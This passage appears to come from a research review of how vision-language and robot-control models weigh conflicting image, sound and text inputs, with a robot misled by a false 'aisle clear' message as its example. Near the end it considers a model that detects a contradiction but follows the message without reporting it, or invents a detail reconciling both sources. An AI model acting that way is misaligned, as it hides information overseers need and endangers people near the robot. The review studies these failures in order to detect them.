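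GPT-5.6-Luna instead followed the text more often when the image showed one written arithmetic problem and the text gave another. Of its answers that matched one source, 66% matched the text, and 60% did when the researchers repeated the test with the same inputs. The researchers had turned its reasoning off, so these answers were close to immediate. Hua and colleagues had already found that preferences differ between models, as Ghosh and colleagues note.

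SIGNPOST-Bench, the test with edited street signs, covers more of the leading models from early 2026. Li, Liu and colleagues report that false signs raised the median error across 20 models in guessing where a photograph was taken from 282 km to 1,347 km. When a false sign named a place that the researchers could locate, the guess fell within 50 km of that place 8% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% for GPT-5.4.

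Just over half of the drop in the average location score came from losing the true signs, though. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 47 with the original signs, 38 with the signs removed and 30 with false ones. Larger models weren't always more robust. Qwen3-VL-235B scored higher than the 30B version with the original signs (43 to 39) but lower with false ones (25 to 29).

None of these experiments includes the strongest models available in December 2026. Those models may well follow false text less often, since Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it less often than most of the weaker models in the same experiments. But GPT-5.6-Luna's preferences differed between charts and arithmetic, which is a reason to test each new model on the conflicts it will face.

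### Clear inputs without stated errors

Most of these experiments use clean text and clear images, with no estimate of the error in either. A camera in fog or glare produces less clear images, and Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Modality Preference* how quickly the balance between image and text can change. They tested Qwen3-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3, which were about equally accurate with the image alone (83 to 87%) and the text alone (86 to 88%). When the two conflicted, three of the models favoured the text, by roughly 55% to 32%. Qwen3-VL was nearly balanced, following the image in 47% of its answers and the text in 42%.

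Moderate blur lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy with the image alone from 85% to 77%, but when the image and text conflicted, it cut the share of answers that followed the image to 14% and raised the share that followed the text to 74%. The model had almost no preference when images were sharp, so its measured preference depends on the image quality tested. Some of that shift is sensible, but counting answers can't show how much, so Barua and colleagues compare models with a Bayesian observer.

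A count also doesn't show why a model followed the text. The model might have misread the image, or read it correctly and still given the text's answer. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) separates the two by asking models about each false claim on its own, as a yes-or-no question about the image. The models rejected 86% of the claims. In the conflict task, they still made errors in 22% of cases where they had rejected the claim, compared with 55% where they had accepted it. Misreading the image makes errors more likely, but better vision alone wouldn't remove them.

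Many of the designs also force a choice. Li, Wang and colleagues offer only two options, and Ghosh and colleagues require a single answer, so a model has little chance to point out the conflict. Forcing a choice is a reasonable way to measure a preference, but it could make a model look less safe than it would be if it could ask a question or stop.

For a safety limit, following a false "clear" is much worse than following a false report of an obstacle. Questions about birds and charts don't have this asymmetry, so a low rate of text following in these experiments can look safer than it is. If a collision is again 100 times as bad as a needless stop, a robot that accepts a false "clear" in only 5% of conflicts, and hits the obstacle each time, does five times as much harm as one that stops at every conflict.

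## Whether models weight evidence by its reliability

Four studies published between November 2025 and October 2026 test whether models weight each source by its reliability, by comparing a model's response to each source alone with its response to both together. All four pair text with images and test mostly small open models. None tests a conflict between two physical sensors.

### A rule that predicts the combined answer

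Barua and colleagues tested four small open models (Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash) on 2,765 items in which an image conflicts with a text passage: 1,000 scanned documents, 1,000 everyday photographs and 765 real-world scenes. In one item, the image shows a green traffic light and the passage says all the lights are red. They tested the models on all 36 combinations of image blur and text noise. At the highest level of text noise, random words replace the whole passage.

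For each item, the researchers measured the log-odds of the text's answer against the image's answer four times: with the question alone, with the text, with the image, and with both. The question alone gives the prior, π, which is the model's leaning before it has any evidence. By Bayes' rule, a source adds to the prior the logarithm of how much more probable that source is under one answer than under the other. Call this the evidence, e. Then

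log-odds with text alone = e_T + π

log-odds with image alone = e_V + π

Subtracting the prior from each measurement gives e_T and e_V. If the text and image are independent once the answer is known, their joint probability is a product, and its logarithm is a sum. The log-odds with both sources should therefore be e_T + e_V + π. A model might overuse one source, so Barua and colleagues add a weight for each:

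log-odds with both = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π

The ratio β_T/β_V is the integration bias.

This rule accounts for reliability in the evidence rather than in the weights. Suppose the robot must decide whether its clearance is 0.8 m or 1.6 m. If errors follow a bell curve, a reading x with standard deviation σ gives evidence for 0.8 m equal to [(x − 1.6)² − (x − 0.8)²]/2σ². The range sensor reads 0.8 m with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, which gives +8. The camera reads 1.6 m with a standard deviation of 0.4 m, which gives −2. The range sensor's evidence is therefore four times as strong as the camera's, the same ratio as their reliabilities in the weighted average. With both weights equal to one, the total is +6, or 99.8% confidence in 0.8 m.

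Barua and colleagues fitted the two weights on the 11 conditions in which at most one source was degraded. They then predicted the log-odds for new items in the 25 conditions that degraded both. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the model's log-odds that each rule explains:

| Model | Follow the more confident source | Add the evidence without weights | Add the weighted evidence |
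|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The weighted sum fits best for every model, although it leaves almost a third of the variation unexplained for Gemma3-4B. Adding the product of the two pieces of evidence as an extra term raised R² by at most 0.001.

Weights from the blur and noise experiment also predicted the results for other kinds of damage almost as well as newly fitted weights did. In these tests, the researchers blacked out a growing share of the image's pixels instead of blurring it, and rewrote the passage to support its answer less and less instead of scrambling it. In one series of rewrites, the brand name on a pair of skis goes from "clearly visible" to "faintly visible" to partial lettering, and the last version doesn't mention a brand.

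### Strong evidence or a heavy weight

The fitted weights explain how a model can follow the text even though it gives images more weight. The ranges below cover the three collections, and the evidence ratios are for clear images and intact passages.

| Model | Text evidence ÷ image evidence | Text weight ÷ image weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.4 to 2.7 | 1.06 to 1.45 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.4 to 2.9 | 0.56 to 0.68 |
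| Gemma3-4B | 1.4 to 3.8 | 0.96 to 1.27 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 1.9 to 3.1 | 0.56 to 0.65 |

For Qwen3.5-4B on real-world scenes, the average evidence is +4.8 from the text and −1.7 from the image. The model's weights are 0.48 for text and 0.71 for images, so the text contributes +2.3 and the image −1.2. Adding the prior of −0.1 gives a total of about +1.0, which means 73% confidence in the text's answer. The model favors the text despite giving the image one and a half times as much weight, because the text evidence is stronger. On documents, where a legible scan provides much stronger evidence, the two contributions nearly cancel.

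Barua and colleagues conclude that "blind faith in text" largely results from stronger textual evidence. This is a persuasive account of the weights, but the evidence term can also contain blind faith, because it measures how far the passage moves the model rather than how far it should. Taken at face value, evidence of +4.8 means odds of about 120 to 1 based on a single unsourced sentence. If one passage in 20 falsely supported the wrong answer, a passage could justify at most about +2.9. A model that believes every caption would have a large e_T but could still have perfectly balanced weights.

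Some of the weight on text may be an effect of position, because the prompts always put the text after the image and many models favour whichever source comes last. The log-odds are also only a proxy for behaviour. When the models reasoned in writing before choosing an answer, their choice matched the log-odds in 75 to 82% of cases, not counting answers that changed when the researchers swapped the option letters.

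Larger models from the same families leaned towards text less than the smaller models did, or about as much. The ratio of the weights ranged from 0.97 to 1.03 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 0.80 to 0.90 for Gemma3-12B, while the ratio for Qwen3.5-9B was close to that of the 4B version.

How models balance image and text varies more between tasks than between kinds of damage. Ghosh and colleagues degraded either the image or the text in steps and measured how far six open models moved towards the clean source. On arithmetic problems, five of the six moved further when the text was damaged, but on charts, all six moved further when the image was damaged. The reversal remained after they adjusted for how much accuracy each model lost with the damaged source alone, and when they replaced the charts with pictures of plain tables. Barua and colleagues' rule can accommodate this by using different weights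 for each task, but then weights measured on documents are a poor guide to how the same model will treat a camera image of a corridor.

### A contradiction that leaves no trace

Under the formula, a model can give the same odds when strong evidence conflicts as when it has no evidence. This matters for safety, but Barua and colleagues don't test it. Suppose both weights are one and there is no prior. Evidence of +6 from the text and −6 from the image adds up to zero, which gives even odds, just as having no evidence would. Yet each source alone would have made the model 99.8% confident, in opposite directions.

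If the evidence is +6 from the text and −3 from the image, the total is +3 and the model is about 95% confident in the text's answer. A single source with evidence of +3 would produce the same output, although in the first case the image alone would have made the model 95% confident of the opposite. The rule has no term for disagreement, so its result doesn't distinguish a contradiction from ordinary weak evidence.

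This can determine whether a robot stops, if it is set to stop whenever the probability of an obstacle is above 1%. Suppose a worker's message adds 6 to the log-odds that the path is clear. If the image subtracts 3, the probability of an obstacle is still about 5% and the robot stops. If the image subtracts only 1, the probability falls to 0.7% and the robot drives on, even though the image alone would have put it at 73%. Driving on is right if the message deserves +6 but a serious mistake if the worker was looking at a different aisle, and the total doesn't show which is the case.

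The review *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (2026) points out that both reliability weighting and its extension with a prior assume that the signals share a source. The log-odds rule also leaves out the probability of a common source, which Körding and colleagues' model uses to keep widely different signals separate.

VLMs may still be able to detect a contradiction, even though the rule fits well. Barua and colleagues built every item in the experiment to contain a conflict, so they couldn't compare how the models respond to conflicting and agreeing sources. They also measured only the relative probability of two answers, which leaves out any probability the model gave to a reply such as "the sources disagree". Running the model on each source separately and comparing the answers easily reveals the disagreement, and Pan and colleagues detect conflicts this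 way in one version of their method.

### Estimating a position or a distance

Robots usually need numbers, such as distances, and researchers can compare a model's numerical estimates with the true values. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) introduces BayesBench, a set of four estimation tasks, and reports results for nine models. The models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two line lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. The first three tasks were presented as text, as an image, or as both. The text and image always showed the same stimulus, so any disagreement between them came from the model's errors in reading them.

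On the path task, GPT-5 Mini had an error of 0.01 with the text alone and 0.2 with the image alone, on a scale where always guessing the middle of the range scores 1. If these errors were unbiased and independent, the image should get about 0.25% of the weight. But when GPT-5 Mini had both sources, the image still pulled its answers away from the much more accurate text. Ma and colleagues attribute the near-perfect text result to the model's reasoning, which they could reduce but not switch off.

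Other models did better. Several gave the image less weight when the researchers blurred it in the line-length task. When Llama-4 Maverick had both the image and the text, its error was lower than that of the best weighted average of its answers from each alone. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that it combines sources in a more sophisticated, non-linear way. It could also mean that the text helped the model read the image, in which case its separate answers would be a poor guide to what it could get from each source.

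BayesBench also includes a consistency score, which measures whether blur, warnings about noise and longer histories make a model rely more on what it expects and less on the current stimulus. The score counts only the direction of each change, so a model can score well and still combine its sources badly. When the published results for the three tasks with images are added up, GPT-5 Mini has the highest total of the nine models, 11.9 out of 15.

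Xie and Alanwar gave models an image and a sentence that could disagree about the position of a marker on a ruled line from 0 to 1. The image showed the marker as a blob at one of six levels of blur, and the sentence gave its position either exactly or as an interval of varying width. In the conflict trials, the two positions differed by 0.05 or 0.10. The researchers estimated the weight a model gave the image from how much its answer changed when the marker's position in the image changed. They then compared that weight with the one an ideal observer would use, given how accurately the model located the marker from the image alone.

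Across six vision-language models, the average weight on the image was between 0.01 and 0.49, while the ideal was between 0.15 and 0.54. The slope measures how much each model's weight changed between conditions compared with how much the ideal changed. A slope of 1 means the weight changed as much as it should have, and a slope of 0 means it didn't respond to the conditions.

| Model | Ideal treats the text as a bell curve | Ideal treats the text as an interval | Interval ideal, no instruction to combine |
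|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

All six models adjusted in the right direction, but two of them were either almost perfect or clearly deficient, depending on the ideal used for comparison. The interval version of the ideal fits the sentence better, because "between 0.4 and 0.6" doesn't imply that the middle is more likely than the ends. Surprisingly, four of the five models tested without the instruction to combine the sources came closer to the ideal than they did with it.

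The interval ideal also assumes that the text is always true. In 39% of the conflict trials, the image showed the marker outside the stated interval, but the ideal observer still answers from inside it. This would be dangerous for the robot. If a worker says that the clearance is between 1.2 and 1.6 m while the range sensor reads 0.8 m with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the same calculation gives 1.27 m, and the robot drives on. Matching the ideal therefore wouldn't make a model safe, and a model that gives the image less weight than the ideal does is even less safe.

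A second experiment by Xie and Alanwar tested models on images that conflicted with what they had learned in training. The researchers recoloured objects in photographs, turning a banana purple, for example, and asked for the colour of either "the banana" or "the object" in a marked box. On clean images, the six models reported the colour shown 64 to 79% of the time. They were 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to do so when the question named the object. As the researchers removed more colour from the photographs, the learned expectation had a larger relative effect in five of the six models, as reliability weighting predicts.

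### Cues that were redundant in training

Xie and Alanwar studied a different question in their robot experiments, because the conflicting instruction was fully legible. They tested two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated tabletop tasks. In one group of tasks, the same scene allows ten different goals, so the robot can identify the goal only from the instruction. In another, each task has its own arrangement of objects, so the robot could learn to recognise the task from the layout. The researchers kept the scene but replaced the instruction with one for a different task that was also possible there.

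Where only the instruction identified the task, both policies carried out the new instruction in 97% of trials. Where the layout also identified the task, OpenVLA-OFT followed the new instruction in 0 to 1% of trials and did the scene's usual task in almost all the others. π0.5 completed the instructed task in 28% of trials, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. A robot given conflicting cues can therefore complete neither task, and a measure that allows only two outcomes would miss this.

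The robots also kept acting when their instructions were unreadable. When gibberish replaced the instruction in the scene with ten goals, OpenVLA-OFT carried out a default task, such as turning on the stove.

Xie and Alanwar suggest that training makes a policy ignore a cue that adds no information beyond what another cue provides. To test this, they retrained OpenVLA on the scene with ten goals, adding a coloured square that identified the task to the corner of every training image. If redundancy alone determined which cues a policy ignores, the policy should have begun to rely on the square and ignore the instruction. Instead, it followed swapped instructions in 92% of trials, compared with 93% without the square. The researchers think the model didn't learn the new cue because it could already use the instruction. That would make the order in which a model learns its cues as important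 as how informative they are, but one failed manipulation is weak evidence for either explanation.

These experiments didn't test sensors, but if the same thing happens with them, it would undermine a common reason for adding backup sensors. A backup range sensor that agrees with the camera throughout training adds little information, so the policy may learn to ignore it. The sensor would then have no influence the first time the two disagreed.

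### Where the studies disagree

*When Modalities Conflict* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates a model's uncertainty from its preference in another way. Its images show coloured shapes, with up to 70 distracting ones, and its text contradicts the image, more or less directly, about a shape's colour. The easiest text says the triangle is blue. Harder texts say it is the same colour as a pentagon, which is blue, or as a familiar blue object.

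The researchers measured uncertainty as entropy, H, which is near zero when a model puts almost all its probability on one word and grows as the probability spreads out. They measured it with the text alone and with the image alone, and calculated the relative uncertainty:

2(H_text − H_image) / (H_text + H_image)

In all six LLaVA and Qwen models tested, the probability of following the text fell steadily as this number rose, meaning as the text became harder relative to the image. A model's balance point is the value at which it follows each source half the time. If the balance point is below zero, the text has to be easier than the image for the model to follow both equally often, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues call an inherent preference for vision. The Qwen models had this preference, while the LLaVA models were neutral or leaned towards text. But the balance points varied considerably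 between datasets, so "inherent" seems too strong.

| Study | Do text and image conflict? | What the researchers measured | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barua and colleagues | Yes, different answers | Log-odds of two answers | The model's response to each source alone |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Yes, different answers | Share of answers that follow the text | The model's uncertainty with each source alone |
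| Ma and colleagues | No, same stimulus | A numerical estimate | The true value and the best weighted average |
| Xie and Alanwar, VLMs | Yes, slightly different positions | A numerical estimate | An ideal observer with the model's own errors |

The first two methods should largely agree. If each source alone leaves a model equally uncertain between two answers, the evidence from each is equally strong but points in opposite directions. Without a prior, Barua and colleagues' rule then favours the text only if the text has the larger weight. A balance point below zero should therefore go with an integration bias below one. But for Qwen2.5-VL, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found a strong preference for vision, while Barua and colleagues found a tilt towards text in the 3B version and almost equal weights in the 7B version. Differences in the tasks could explain the disagreement, since naming the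 colour of a shape is much simpler than reading a scanned document.

Xie and Alanwar's results look more worrying than Barua and colleagues' mainly because Xie and Alanwar use a stricter standard. If a model reads an image accurately but reports little confidence in it, Barua and colleagues would record weak visual evidence and perhaps a normal weight, whereas Xie and Alanwar would record that the model underuses an accurate source. Xie and Alanwar's standard is more useful for deciding whether a robot keeps its distance from an obstacle, because the obstacle's position doesn't depend on the model's confidence. The choice of standard matters a lot for Phi-4-multimodal, which got a decent score on Ma and colleagues' consistency measure, which counts only direction, but had the lowest slope in Xie and Alanwar's experiment.

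The studies also differ on whether models blend their sources or switch between them. Barua and colleagues reject the explanation that models always follow the more confident source. Yet Xie and Alanwar found that 39 to 78% of answers on the ruler task were exactly the midpoint of the interval in the text. An average weight of 0.3 on the image therefore often meant that a model copied the text in most trials and read the image in the others. These findings can both be true because Barua and colleagues measured probabilities, which can shift gradually, while Xie and Alanwar set their models to give the most probable output, which changes abruptly once one option overtakes the other. A robot that acts on the most probable output could therefore go from stopping to driving on after a tiny change in the image.

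Zhang, Wang and colleagues found signs of this competition inside the models. They recorded the leading answer at each layer and counted how often it switched between the text's answer and the image's. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, it switched 1.43 times on average when the relative uncertainty was close to the balance point, and 0.71 times when one source was clearly easier. Switches were rarer still when the text described a different object, at 0.35 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the contradiction itself seems to matter more than the extra sentence. The researchers attribute the models' divided answers near the balance point to this switching. The counts fit that explanation but don't show which parts of the network cause the leading answer to change.

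## Where in the network the conflict is settled

Counting how often a VLM's leading answer changes from one layer to the next doesn't show what happens to the evidence the model rejects. For example, a model might accept a worker's message that the aisle is clear while one of its layers still represents the obstacle in the camera image. Separate software might be able to read that layer and stop the robot.

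Researchers read intermediate layers in two ways. A logit lens takes the step that turns the last layer's numbers into word probabilities and applies it to an earlier layer. A probe is a simple classifier trained to recover a fact, such as the object named in a caption, from a layer's numbers. Both can show that a layer contains information, but not that the model uses it.

Activation patching tests whether a component of the network has a causal effect on the model's answer. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes it as replacing the component's activation (the numbers it produces) with its activation from a run on a different input. If the answer changes, the component influences it.

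Researchers can also adjust attention heads, the units within a layer that each compute their own attention weights. They can multiply a head's output by zero to switch the head off, or by ten to amplify it.

### Asking what one channel contains

In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired images with false captions, such as a picture of a car captioned "an image of a horse". They asked four models with 7 billion parameters either what was in the image or what the caption said. Because the question specifies the image or the caption, the right answer doesn't depend on which is more reliable.

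The models still confused the image with the caption, and most wrong answers came from the one the question wasn't about. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy on questions about the caption than on questions about the image. Qwen2.5-VL did well on ordinary photographs from the Pascal VOC collection, but on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, it identified the object in the image 34.5% of the time.

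Missing information doesn't seem to explain the errors. On Pascal VOC, probes after the early layers identified both the object in the image and the object in the caption very accurately, whichever one the question was about. Another probe, which distinguished matching image-caption pairs from mismatched ones, approached 100% accuracy in the final layers.

Whether the image or the caption dominated the model's internal states predicted its errors. Hua and colleagues grouped the last layer's states by similarity, then measured how closely the groups matched the images' labels and the captions' labels. The gap between the two measures correlated with accuracy at 0.94 across models, datasets and questions.

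The researchers then amplified individual heads in Qwen2.5-VL. Router heads favoured whichever channel the question named, while promotion heads favoured the same channel every time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after multiplying one head's output by ten:

| Head amplified | Pascal VOC, image question | Pascal VOC, caption question | CIFAR-10, image question | CIFAR-10, caption question |
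|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 86.0 | 34.5 | 98.3 |
| Router (layer 11) | 95.2 | 92.3 | 44.5 | 98.1 |
| Image promotion (layer 19) | 96.3 | 55.0 | 47.5 | 90.5 |
| Caption promotion (layer 13) | 73.5 | 96.3 | 24.8 | 99.3 |

A single head can shift many answers, but none of these three heads raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 images above 50%. Amplifying the router head also did not always help, and it lowered accuracy on caption questions from 78% to 73% when the captions described a bird's colour.

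### Early and late commitment

*Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* (2026) introduces CLEVR-CONFLICT, a dataset of images paired with text that contradicts them. LLaVA-v1.6 followed the image in 9.2% of cases and Qwen2.5-VL in 80.7%. A logit lens showed that LLaVA's answer was settled around the middle of the network, while Qwen2.5-VL's answer flipped sharply in the late layers.

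They also replaced the outputs of MLP blocks, the part of each layer that processes every token separately after attention has mixed information between tokens. Doing this where each model commits to an answer reversed 73.3% of Qwen2.5-VL's text-following answers but only 23.4% of LLaVA's. The researchers attribute the difference to the decision being concentrated in Qwen2.5-VL and distributed in LLaVA. But Qwen2.5-VL rarely followed the text. If every answer that didn't follow the image followed the text, the intervention changed about 14% of all Qwen2.5-VL's answers and 21% of LLaVA's.

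The MLP blocks reinforced the model's language-based expectations only when conflicting text had already activated them, so the blocks don't cause text following on their own. Adding a fixed offset vector could also push answers towards either channel without retraining the model.

Other experiments found a smaller role for MLP blocks. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025), interventions on the last three MLP blocks of LLaVA-NeXT (also called LLaVA-v1.6) and Gemma 3 had little effect, while interventions on selected attention heads had a much larger effect. But the images in that experiment conflicted with what the models had learned in training rather than with a text, and the last three blocks come well after the middle of the network. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), which also studied conflicts with learned knowledge, located the critical layers in the second half of the network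 in four of five models.

Results for LLaVA-v1.6 itself also differ somewhat. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, traced its 7B version on photographs with false descriptions. When the model wrongly followed the text, the image's answer was on average more probable in the early and middle layers, and the text's answer became more probable only in the late layers. Different images or different definitions of commitment might explain why the CLEVR-CONFLICT results suggest an earlier decision. Logit-lens readings of early layers also need caution, because the model's final step is trained only on the last layer's output.

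To rule out poor vision as a cause, Li, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly when given a true description. This doesn't fully work, because the true description also supports the right answer, so a model could pass without recognising anything in the photograph. The image answer's lead in the middle layers is better evidence that the model recognised what the photograph showed.

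The prediction changed abruptly at similar depths whether image and text agreed or conflicted, so a late change isn't in itself a sign of conflict. The direction of the change was more informative. In 85% of the errors it favoured the text, while in 89% of correct answers to conflicts it favoured the image or the preference held steady.

### Making a model use the specified channel

Pan and colleagues used activation patching to look for attention heads that determine which channel the answer follows. They ran each of four models on every conflict with both channels, with the image alone and with the text alone. They then inserted each head's output from the single-channel runs into the run with both. A head scored highly only if its image-only output moved the answer towards the image and its text-only output moved it towards the text. Using ten examples per model, they selected 30 "arbitration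 heads" from more than 1,000.

To make a model rely on a specified channel, they raise these heads' attention scores for that channel's tokens and lower them for the other's. The table shows how often answers matched the image on MC², a set of 2,000 photographs with conflicting descriptions:

| Model | Image alone | Both channels | Both, told to use the image | Both, heads adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
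| Qwen3-VL-8B | 85% | 47% | 61% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84% | 33% | 49% | 60% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 87% | 33% | 39% | 61% |
| InternVL3-8B | 83% | 30% | 42% | 52% |

Adjusting the heads worked better than an instruction, but worse than removing the text. Steering towards the text worked better, with 81 to 87% of answers matching the text. Adjusting the same heads also worked on other datasets. On simple coloured shapes, the models gave the specified channel's answer at least 97% of the time in both directions.

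If it is already clear that a robot should trust its camera, the robot could ignore the message. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that using one channel could be a strong alternative in their tests, but they prefer to keep both because each can add useful information when they agree. When the text agreed with the image, the four models matched the image 94 to 96% of the time, better than any of them did with the image alone.

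At the strength used in the main tests, the adjustment raises the top head's attention scores by about 30 for one channel and lowers them by about 30 for the other. Because attention weights depend on the exponential of the scores, this changes the ratio between the two channels' weights by a factor of e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶, so the head practically stops using the losing channel. Lower-ranked heads get a smaller adjustment, and the rest of the network still receives both channels.

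Adjusting 30 random heads in Qwen3-VL had almost no effect, so the choice of heads matters. But adjusting every head worked nearly as well as adjusting the selected 30 (77% compared with 80%). Adjusting the selected heads is therefore enough to redirect the answer, but this does not show that the model normally settles conflicts there.

Steering a model's preference between pictures and text also doesn't give it good judgement about which to trust. When *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* applied an earlier steering method to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reducing the model's reliance on pictures could increase its reliance on text. In both experiments, a person has to decide which source the model should trust.

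### Sounds that a model encodes but doesn't report

In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested how Qwen2.5-Omni-3B handles conflicts between sound and video, using 250 ordinary videos and 250 with a soundtrack from a different video. They asked the model to describe what it saw and heard, and another language model scored the descriptions. The model's descriptions of sound scored 60% on ordinary videos and 23% on mismatched ones.

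Yet a logit lens applied to the audio tokens produced words such as "drill", "horse" and "keyboard", mainly in the last five layers. For mismatched videos, the decoded words captured 61.4% of the sounds. The gaps were similar for MiniCPM-o 2.6 (75% in the decoded words against 22% in the descriptions) and VideoLLaMA 2.1 (60% against 34%). These gaps are probably somewhat exaggerated, because descriptions lose points for invented sounds and decoded words do not.

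Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers blocked attention from the words being generated to the video, nine layers at a time. Blocking it in the final layers improved Qwen2.5-Omni's performance on sound by about 50% in relative terms, bringing it close to its performance on ordinary videos. Blocking attention to the audio in those layers instead reduced its performance by up to half. VideoLLaMA 2.1 also improved greatly when the video was blocked, but MiniCPM-o 2.6 improved less. These results are good evidence that the picture interferes with sound late in the network, where both feed into the answer.

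Selvakumar and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from training that relies heavily on images. Eighty-five percent of the words Qwen2.5-Omni used for sounds were among the top three choices of Qwen2.5-VL, a related vision-language model that received only the video. Some of this overlap is legitimate, because half the videos had their original soundtrack and a picture of a dog is a reasonable clue to barking. But Qwen2.5-Omni also described the sound of a helicopter as "clear and distinct" when the soundtrack contained a crying baby and a child speaking.

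Sudheer, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs*, asked VideoLLaMA 2-7B whether a video and its sound matched. The model settled on an answer around layer 25.5, close to the end of the network. Attention heads that seemed to help it with conflicts were earlier, in layers 15 to 18. The researchers infer that the model detects the conflict and then overrides it, although they call the link correlational.

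The evidence for those heads is weak. Sudheer and colleagues counted a head as helpful if switching it off raised the failure rate by at least one percentage point in 100 examples, a change that a single answer could produce. They also used only conflicting clips to trace where the model commits, so it may commit just as late when sound and picture agree.

Errors may begin earlier in the network. *C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of more than 3,300 tasks that combine text, sound, images and video. It also measures how evenly the middle layers of three open models spread attention across text, sound and images, leaving out video because it needed too much memory. Attention was more even for correct answers than for wrong ones in five of six combinations of model and task type. Across ten models, 86 to 95% of errors involved relying on one channel and ignoring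 the others.

Narrow attention therefore tends to come before a wrong answer, but a difficult question could cause both. In the conflict tasks, correct and wrong answers differed in evenness of attention by 0.43 standard deviations, which is too little to predict errors reliably. If the values follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen correct answer would have more even attention than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 62% of the time. Attention is also an imperfect measure of influence. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* reports that text can still determine the answer when image tokens receive attention.

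### Can a detector read the losing evidence?

In *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Michaels and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to detect conflict inside LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The images showed coloured shapes, and in conflicting inputs the caption gave the wrong colour. From layer 10 onwards, the probe accurately separated conflicts from other inputs. The test used colours that weren't in the training examples, and some inputs without a conflict mentioned a different shape's colour, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising colours or counting colour words.

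Such a detector needs only one run of the model, whereas Pan and colleagues' detector needs separate runs for the image and the text. Their detector caught 83% of conflicts but also raised a false alarm on 26% of consistent inputs, measured on the examples used to set its threshold. If one input in 100 contained a conflict, a robot that stopped at every alarm would stop on about 27% of inputs, and only about 3% of those stops would be for real conflicts.

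A probe might do better, but these experiments used systems very different from a robot. None tested a range sensor or a policy that controls movement. Nearly all the models researchers examined internally are open and have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and many share components, so similar results aren't independent confirmation. A probe trained on coloured shapes may have learned something specific to colours, and it can't recover evidence that the image encoder never captured, such as a thin chain in a blurred image.

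The results of these interventions could also have other explanations. Patching and strong amplification can put a network into states that ordinary inputs never produce, so a component that changes the answer under those conditions may matter less in normal use. Blocking the video improves descriptions of sound, but removing a misleading input could help no matter which component normally combines the two. This uncertainty matters less for a detector than for steering, because a detector can work without a correct account of how the model reaches its answer.

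Nguyen and colleagues found that the probe's estimate of conflict was strong and consistent when the model was undecided between the two answers, but weaker on average and more variable when the model was confident. This is a more serious problem for a detector, because a robot can already slow down when its model is undecided. It needs the detector most when the model is wrongly confident that the aisle is clear, so engineers would have to measure how many of those errors the detector catches.

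## Whether models notice and report the conflict

A robot needs a separate conflict detector only if its model doesn't report conflicts itself. Suppose a worker reports by message that the aisle is clear, the camera image shows a pallet across it, and the model sends the robot ahead. The model may have failed to detect the pallet, or detected it without comparing it with the message. It may also have detected the contradiction and followed the message without reporting the conflict, or generated a false detail that would make both sources true, such as a gap beside the pallet wide enough for the robot.

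The robot drives on in all four cases, but each needs a different repair. Better vision, for example, helps only if the model missed the pallet. Researchers can separate the cases by changing the question:

| What went wrong | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The model misread the image | Ask about the image without the message | The model still misses the pallet |
| The model never compared the sources | Ask whether the image and the message agree | The model finds the conflict only when asked |
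| The model found the conflict but didn't report it | Examine its written reasoning or internal activity during the original task | The conflict appears there but not in the answer |
| The model invented a detail | Let it answer freely, then check each detail against the inputs | A detail appears in neither source |

A model that doesn't report a conflict may never have compared its sources, or it may have found the conflict and left it out. These cases are hard to tell apart because asking the model whether its sources agree prompts it to compare them. None of the experiments below fully separates the two cases, and all of them test text, images and sound, not range sensors.

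### Rejecting a claim and following it anyway

The eight decision models in *MM-SystemOneBias* return one answer from a fixed list, with a probability for each option, and write no explanation. In one task, the model judges from an image whether a robot has finished a job, such as putting a cloth on a purple mat. The paper then adds a description that contradicts the image.

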